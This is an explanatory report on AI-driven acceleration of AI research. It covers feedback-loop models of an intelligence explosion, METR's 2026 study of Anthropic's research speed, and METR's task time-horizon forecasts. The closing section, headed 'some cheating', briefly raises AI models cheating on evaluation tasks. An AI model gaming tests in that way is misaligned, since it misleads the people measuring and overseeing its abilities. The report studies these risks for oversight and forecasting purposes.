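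Another problem with historical estimates is that the number of chips was growing the whole time. Some algorithms help mainly in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If the number of chips stopped growing, progress in algorithms might slow too, and in that case the estimates of r would be too high. But developers with ever more chips had little reason to look for methods that suit small runs, and they might find many if they had to.

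*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for r to project the pace of AI progress after full automation. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing at ten times today's pace within about 1.5 years.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that r stays constant. In the simple model above, a tenfold increase in pace requires software quality to improve about 130-fold if r is 1.9, 1,000-fold if it is 1.5, and a millionfold if it is 1.2. Nobody knows whether software can improve that much, so a small change in r greatly affects how plausible the tenfold figure is.

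### How strong the loop is now

AI systems don't yet do all AI research, so r alone cannot show whether progress is feeding on itself today. Cunningham and colleagues break the loop into three parts. Research improves algorithms, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. Progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or training compute, if

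r × c × u > 1

Here c is the gain in capability from more efficient algorithms, and u is the gain in research effort from more capable models. In the fully automated model, c × u is 1 by assumption, so the condition reduces to r > 1.

The team measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. Across past models, c is about 6.5, so each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. With r = 1, the condition becomes u > 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

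The actual gain seems to be smaller. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the gain is about 9% per point, a little under 60% of what the condition requires. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but they think it is getting stronger, because recent models have added more to research than earlier ones did.

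This result could easily be wrong in either direction. The fourfold figure is a self-report, and the team thinks it is very likely too high. It also covers only people's own work, and research needs chips too. Suppose people account for a third of research effort, which is roughly the share of model-training costs spent on researchers' pay in one estimate the team cites. Quadrupling their productivity would then raise total effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, which is only about 3% per ECI point.

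Other changes have the opposite effect. With the tenfold estimate of efficiency growth, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. The 9% is also an average over 16 points. If productivity rose by half over the first 10 points and the rest of the fourfold gain came in the last six, each of those six would have added about 18%, enough to meet the original condition.

Two of the economists call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft" in a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. They say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The most uncertain number is u. Laboratories could help estimate it much more precisely, for example by publishing how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, or by measuring how much more gets done with each new model. A later section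 covers one attempt to measure the speed-up at Anthropic.

### More agents are not the same as more researchers

Spending more on AI agents may help less than hiring more people. METR tested this on NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. People cost more at first, roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, but their returns diminished much more slowly.

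*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares agents to a robot that helps to pick apples. If the robot can reach only the lower branches, a second robot adds little once those branches are bare. This would help explain why agents can get impressive results on optimisation tasks but do poorly at open-ended research. It is also a reason to be careful with claims about millions of AI researchers. But a better model, like a taller robot, may be able to find improvements that its predecessor could not.

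### When experiments need chips

Even very good AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests take chips. The effect of a fixed number of chips depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace experiments. If labour L and experiment compute E have equal weights, research output is

Y = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

At σ = 1 this becomes √(L × E). Both inputs start at 1 in the table, and only labour grows.

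| Research labour | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 1 | Output at σ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

At σ = 0.5, an infinite number of brilliant AI researchers would only double output. They could choose their experiments more carefully, but past a certain point they would have to wait for the results.

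Fixed experiment compute still limits research when the elasticity is 1. If AI labour grows in proportion to software quality, research effort grows only with the square root of quality. An intelligence explosion then requires r > 2 rather than r > 1, and all three of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r are below 2.

Eth and Davidson (2025) answer this objection well in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, pointing out that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given kind. Both inputs then grow with software quality, and the condition is again r > 1.

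The reply works only if the experiments stay the same size. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. They reasoned that if laboratories shift heavily towards chips when chips become cheaper, the two inputs must be fairly easy to swap. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, describe the results as inconclusive.

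Much of the difficulty is deciding what counts as an increase in experiment compute. Suppose a laboratory gets ten times as many chips while its largest training run becomes ten times as big. It can run ten times as many experiments if small ones are good enough, but no more than before if useful experiments have to be a fixed fraction of the largest run. The same spending data can therefore support quite different answers. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software-only explosion is not possible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest runs.

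The evidence is mixed on which case is more realistic. Researchers have predicted the results of large pretraining runs from very small ones. But in the ScaleRL study, researchers comparing recipes after 10,000 GPU-hours would have picked one with a lower maximum performance. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could learn more by randomly varying how much labour and compute its teams get. Because this would be expensive, they also suggest a survey asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

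The same arithmetic applies when AI can improve only part of the training process. Suppose generating answers and updating the weights each take half the compute in an RL run. If AI cuts the compute needed to generate answers to a tenth, the whole run becomes 1.82 times as efficient. Even if generating answers took no compute, the run would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI can also improve the remaining parts.

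### How much stronger the feedback must get

Forethought, a research organisation where Tom Davidson works, has made the most detailed case that the loop will be strong enough. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden guess that a software explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into the same period. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, which came from both better software and more compute, but the explosion would have to achieve it through software alone.

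Besides the simple condition on r, Davidson and Houlden's model includes estimates of how much full automation would initially speed up research, how far software is from its limits, and how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel. Software's limits force even an explosion with r > 1 to end.

These probabilities are best read as informed guesses. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers. A reader of the LessWrong version complained that half the inputs to one important estimate came from guesses by five lab employees, and worried that the formal presentation would make the results look better supported than they are.

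Chan and colleagues are more cautious about numbers but just as worried about the outcome. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news article, reports that the laboratory employees signed in a personal capacity.

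They expect a large effect mainly because the AI workforce could be so large. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers. Once AI systems match human experts at today's running costs, one company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of experts. At the current pace of efficiency gains, that workforce would grow another hundredfold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

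Chan and colleagues think the gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold for an explosion, but they cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it isn't an independent finding. The field is small. Davidson and Eth also co-wrote the September paper, and Whitfill worked on the estimates of r, the study of compute bottlenecks and the calibration. Agreement between these papers is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if separate teams had reached it with separate data.

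Ramez Naam, a novelist who writes about technology, argues that the feedback would have to become several times stronger to cause an explosion. He has been sceptical since at least 2014, when Hertling replied to two of his essays in *The singularity is still closer than it appears* (Hertling, 2014). Hertling compared the question to estimating the number of extraterrestrial civilisations, which depends on a series of probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

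In this calibration, whether Naam is right depends on how much of the research the fourfold productivity gain applies to. If it applies to all of it, the loop would need to strengthen by a factor of less than two to produce an explosion. If it applies only to people's share of the work, and that share is a third, the loop would need to become about five times as strong. The second reading seems more realistic, because faster coding doesn't shorten training runs. Even so, the fivefold gap could close quickly if AI took over whole research projects instead of just speeding up the people who run them, because u would then jump.

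### Chips, laboratories and other fields

All these conditions hold the number of chips fixed. This simplification is useful because software can improve in days while factories and data centres take years to build, but it leaves out other ways for AI to speed itself up. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* treats software as only one of three feedback loops. More capable AI also earns more money, which buys more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to a later version of their model. Chan and colleagues cite work by Davidson and others, which finds that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could cause an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate.

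The hardware loop depends on more than research, because someone must still manufacture the better chips that an AI system designs and supply powered data centres to run them. Cunningham and colleagues note that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled after local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

Physical experiments cause similar delays in other sciences. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, another Forethought paper, predicts that AI that can replace human research labour will compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. That seems more plausible for fields that run mostly on computers. If half the time in a biology project is spent growing cells and half thinking, even instant thinking would only double the project's speed. AI could reduce the waiting by designing better experiments, but the cells would still take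 time to grow. Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because of experiments, supply chains and regulation.

The biggest gap in the argument for superintelligence is that accelerating progress may not be broad. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Their condition for accelerating algorithmic progress depends only on the narrow ones. A system could therefore keep getting better at making language models cheaper to train while its medical or political judgement improved slowly. The team considers an acceleration in easily checked work, such as software and mathematics, more likely in the near term than a broad one.

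Narrow progress could still lead to broader advances. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system searching for ways to raise benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps updating its weights while in use. Karpathy sees the lack of that kind of learning as one of the main obstacles to AGI. AI research agents might well find such an algorithm if doing so only takes trying enough ideas and measuring the results. But it may require the research judgement that agents lacked in the shadow evaluations, in which case the loop could speed up for some time without producing it.

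## METR's 2026 assessment of AI-assisted research at Anthropic

The calibration in the last section relied on a guess by Anthropic's staff about how much Claude helps them. On 5 November 2026, METR published a study that used the company's internal records instead. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason.

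### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

The team held about 15 interviews. According to extracts quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it also saw data on pretraining, RL, training compute, headcount, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

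METR also saw benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October.

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the removed evidence, and they did depend on it. In the text translated in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR also warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

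Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the redacted details are commercially sensitive and would also help other developers go faster, worsening the risks. He gives both reasons for the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell how much each one counted.

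### How to measure a change of speed

METR's main measure is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's index treats benchmarks rather like exam questions of unknown difficulty. It assumes that a model with capability C scores, on a benchmark with difficulty D,

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known results. If D is 140 and α is 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 scores 50%, one at 150 scores 73% and one at 160 scores 88%.

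Once every new model scores nearly 100% on a test, the index can still distinguish them using harder tests, as long as some models have been scored on both the old test and the harder ones. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Anthropic's version also includes models that only Anthropic can test.

A standard way to look for a change of speed is to fit a line with one bend:

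C = a + bt + d × max(0, t − t₀)

Here t is time, t₀ is the date of the bend, b is the yearly gain before it and d is the extra yearly gain after it. The ratio of the new speed to the old one is (b + d)/b. For example, if a company's models gained 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio would be 1.9.

This ratio is sensitive to the earlier slope. If better data showed that the models had been gaining 14 points a year before the bend, the ratio would fall to 19/14, or about 1.4, even if the recent results stayed the same. The ratio is also sensitive to the last few models, because points at the end of a line have the most influence on its slope. It also assumes that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down, which is a convention of the index that no one has confirmed by measurement.

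### Twice as fast, or perhaps 1.4 times

METR estimates that Anthropic's AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Drawing also on the redacted evidence, METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. The team did not fully agree on this. METR initially thought a large acceleration would be surprising, given diminishing returns and the dependence on compute.

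Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its own trend could be the better guide to real ability.

*Over eight months of progress in two*, an outside analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, instead raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its index relative to Epoch AI's independent tests. Nobody outside Anthropic can settle this without the internal scores. The gap between 1.9 and 1.4 matters because 1.4 times would be a noticeable improvement but not much of a break with the past.

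The unreleased models also raise the estimate. Thezvi notes that Anthropic estimated at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document published with that model in September, and about 1.7 in a system card for a Haiku model. METR reached 1.9 after adding newer internal models. Including the internal models makes it much harder to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate, though someone who saw only the public models could reasonably argue this. Only Anthropic and METR have the internal models' full results.

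AECI also measures only some kinds of work. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Ability on such tasks can far exceed other abilities, as it did in mathematics. METR also says the index may be too pessimistic, because it has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world.

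### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the present acceleration, perhaps 80%. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would be making Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast.

METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the line to bend in October 2025. Compute may still have contributed a great deal to progress, but it cannot explain the bend if it grew at the same rate before and after that date. This counts against the suggestion in *Over eight months of progress in two* that Anthropic might have achieved the Mythos results by using an unusually large amount of compute, in which case progress would slow again once compute returned to its trend.

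Ruling out one cause of the acceleration doesn't show that AI was responsible, because Anthropic could also have hired better researchers, given them more chips for experiments or had a run of good ideas. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since then. The 80% figure is a judgement about how much of the acceleration to attribute to each cause, and much of the evidence behind it is secret.

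Matheus Popst, commenting on the Alignment Forum, offers a more sceptical explanation for the wider trend. The Epoch index began to rise faster at least 18 months before AI coding tools could have helped researchers much, so something else must have caused the acceleration. He suspects that developers were scaling up expensive new methods from a very low starting point, which can produce fast progress only for a while. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) partly supports this. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, as one would expect if RL was cheap to scale at first.

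This makes it risky to infer AI's contribution from the shape of a curve. The objection is weaker against METR's result, because METR's earlier period ran until October 2025 and already included the first reasoning models. A second burst from a different method could still have the same effect, and it would end when that method became too expensive.

Staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. McCandlish summarises METR as finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This is consistent with the shadow evaluations, in which agents ran experiments well but chose them badly. Because the speed-up came mainly from assistance, the assessment provides little evidence about how fast research would go without people.

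### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees gave much larger estimates. In informal Slack polls and interviews, those using the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the figure they gave a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express.

Both numbers can be roughly right if AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose a research project used to take 100 days, of which 55 went on coding and other tasks that AI now does 12 times as fast. Those 55 days shrink to 4.6. The other 45 go on waiting for training runs, deciding what to try and agreeing on the results, and they don't change. The project now takes 49.6 days, so it is about twice as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor of s, and each part has to wait for the one before, the whole speeds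 up by

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

With the sixfold gain that employees reported earlier, the same project would go 1.85 times as fast, so going from sixfold to twelvefold saves fewer than five days. Giving AI more of the work has a much larger effect. If the twelvefold gain applied to 90% of the project, the project would go 5.7 times as fast.

The 55% is the share that makes the two numbers fit, so the calculation cannot confirm either of them. The employees may also be wrong. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, cites an earlier METR experiment in which programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. Unlike Anthropic's staff, those programmers had little experience with AI tools, but the study is a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed.

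It is also unclear what people mean by "productive". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict definition: a fourfold gain is as valuable as having every employee, without AI, do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached even that. An engineer who builds a tool in an hour that would once have taken 12 may well report a twelvefold gain, even if nobody would have bothered to build it before.

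### From lines of code to research

Kwa tried to estimate the gain from something more objective. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa assumed that researchers once spent half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest model, output then grows by

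8^0.5 = 2.83

The result hardly changes if coding is a better or worse substitute for a researcher's other work. In the table, σ is again the elasticity of substitution, here between coding and that other work.

| σ | Coding speed-up needed | Time now spent coding | Gain in researcher's output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8.0 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
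| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

Researchers must be coding extremely fast to produce eight times as much code if code is a poor substitute for other tasks, because they turn to those tasks once the code is done. They need a smaller speed-up if code is a good substitute, because they then spend most of their day coding. The two effects nearly cancel out.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. METR's earlier experiment gives a rough estimate that AI writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same job. If that is right, Kwa calculates that the gain falls to between 1.84 and 2.08 in a version of the model that separates routine code from important code. People may also write a lot of barely useful code because writing it has become so easy. His overall estimate of the gain is about 2.5.

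To get from a researcher's output to the company's progress, Kwa brings in compute, using a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher:

speed of research = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With compute held fixed, a 2.5-fold labour gain makes research about 1.7 times as fast, which is close to the contribution implied by METR's 80%. Doubling the speed of research would require researchers to become about 3.5 times as productive. If they had become 12 times as productive at everything, research would be going nearly four times as fast. On this formula, either the staff's figure covers only part of their jobs or it is much too high. The agreement on 1.7 is mildly reassuring, but the exponents are rough estimates and Kwa works for METR, whose result they seem to support.

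### What the companies count

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its own AI research Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leading", AI completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

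Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and no measured area had reached AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

This is a fast change, but the 26% figure measures who does the work, not how quickly it gets done. If the 26% were a share of working time, the tasks Claude led took no time and everything else stayed the same, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The actual gain could be larger, since AI also helps with most of the other tasks, or smaller, since people still have to supervise.

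Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to rate them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky, and that there is no standard method other laboratories could use to publish comparable figures.

Anthropic's June figures are narrower but easier to interpret. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a recurring test of making training code run faster, Claude Opus 4 achieved roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. These tests have a clear score, but nobody outside the company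 has audited them. A 52-fold speed-up on a test program is also weak evidence of how much a laboratory could speed up a production system its engineers have spent years optimising.

OpenAI's evidence is similar. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning by March 2028. No outside group has published a study of OpenAI's research speed comparable to METR's study of Anthropic, so the lower estimate for all developers is the best available hint of whether the acceleration is general.

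### METR's reviews of the risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports that assess, among other things, whether its models could speed up AI research dangerously. METR reviewed the February 2026 report, which argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report's evidence did not adequately support it.

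Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how staff used the model. METR said the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic's report had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before AI could do it entirely by itself. METR accepted the report's conclusion largely because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence.

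METR later found a large acceleration from AI assistance, which makes the objection about partial automation look stronger than it did at the time. Anthropic was slower to report such a large effect. In April, the Mythos Preview system card described the acceleration as "well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI and said it was concentrated in engineering, not research judgement. The August risk report said research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, though Benzinga (2026) notes that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were no longer registering improvements.

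According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the August report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The public statement was therefore literally consistent with the central estimate but did not show how close it was to two. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

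The system card and the August report compare the speed of research with what it would be without AI, while METR's 1.9 compares recent progress with earlier progress, whatever the cause. If METR is right that AI accounts for 80% of the change, AI's contribution is a little below two, which makes Anthropic's cautious wording easier to defend. If AI was already helping before October 2025, the comparison with a world without AI would give a higher number.

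The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, according to thezvi. Anthropic has reasons to prefer a high estimate and reasons to prefer a low one. It was preparing to sell shares to the public in November, and investors like fast progress, but a higher estimate would trigger its safety commitments. McCandlish said that Anthropic's models were speeding up its research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He promised a separate company report in the following weeks on its speed of progress and its position under the policy.

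### No visible bottleneck

METR also looked for anything that might stop progress over the next 12 months. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments, and no strong sign of diminishing returns. It therefore sees a significant risk that progress will accelerate further, though whether a doubling can sustain itself depends on the conditions in the economic models.

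This finding is the hardest for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. METR isn't confident in it. METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and more data might have changed it again. A year is also a short period for this question, since chips ordered long ago will still be arriving.

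## Forecasting from METR's time horizon

METR looked only twelve months ahead for bottlenecks at Anthropic. Longer forecasts often start from a chart that METR has published since March 2025, which shows the length of tasks that AI models can complete and how fast that length is growing. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, AI researchers and Wall Street investors study the chart for signs that progress is speeding up or slowing down. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that METR chose task length because AI agents seemed to struggle more with long sequences of actions than with single steps.

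### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) assembles 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program that tests trading strategies run far faster by rewriting it for a GPU takes eight hours.

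Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock. The length of a task, t, is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and a program scored the results. For each model, the team fitted the curve

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the model's chance of success, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty by how long a human would take, and the model usually finishes several times faster.

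A forum post in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply a β of about 0.8. The resulting curve gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of succeeding at an eight-hour task and puts its 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

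A model may consistently succeed at some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and consistently fail at others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running GPT-5 again would help only with the mixed group.

The last step is to plot log h against each model's release date and fit a straight line. If the line's slope is b per day, the horizon doubles every (log 2)/b days. For models from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

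### Seven months, four months or 89 days

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of many of the models. The table combines these estimates with earlier and later ones.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
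| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |

METR later corrected a fitting mistake that had raised some recent values in the January table by up to 20%.

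The doubling time depends on where the line starts and which tasks METR uses.

| Models released since | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (old estimates for the earliest models) |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

In 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both estimated a doubling time of about four months. The differences between estimates become large as they compound. In a year, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold, one that doubles every four months grows eightfold, and one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold.

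Part of the apparent speed-up came from the new tasks. They lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes a trend line fitted to these estimates steeper. METR thinks the revised suite is better but has a slightly different mix of task difficulties. METR gives no confidence interval for the 89-day figure, which is probably the least reliable one.

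### How long until a month of work

Kwa and colleagues used a work-month of 167 hours as a milestone. If the horizon is h today and doubles every D months, it reaches a target H after

D × log₂(H/h)

months. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, 167 hours is 13.9 times as long, or 3.8 doublings. The table extends the calculation to a quarter and a year of work.

| Target | Doublings | Months at 7 months each | At 4 months each | At 89 days each |
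| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Month (167 hours) | 3.8 | 27 | 15 | 11 |
| Quarter (500 hours) | 5.4 | 38 | 22 | 16 |
| Year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | 52 | 30 | 22 |

The time horizon would therefore reach one work-month in spring 2028, May 2027 or January 2027. These dates also depend on Opus 4.6's true horizon, which is uncertain. At four months per doubling, reaching a work-month would take 20 months if Opus 4.6's horizon was 5 hours, but only 5 months if it was 66 hours.

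*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November 2026, contains a new version of the chart. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays The Information's account that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks of about a working week and that the doubling time is now 3.6 months. If a week is 40 hours, the horizon doubled 1.7 times between Opus 4.6 in February and Astra in September, or once every four months. The seven-month trend would have predicted a horizon of 24 hours by September. This comparison mixes two task suites, so it is only a rough check, but it favours the faster trends. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, two more doublings from Astra would bring the horizon to a work-month around April 2027.

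Even forecasters who know the chart well have been too cautious. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes its author's forecast, made early in 2026, of the best horizon at the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of exceeding about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached half the median within weeks.

### Few long tasks, and some cheating

METR needs tasks that a model usually fails to find the length at which it succeeds half the time. The revised suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them, and the other 26 times are estimates. The upper end of Opus 4.6's interval is so high because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's David Rein urged readers to take the noise in this estimate seriously. Since May 2026, METR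 has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the revised suite. The November suite includes much longer tasks, though Kinniment and colleagues still say such abilities are getting harder to measure.

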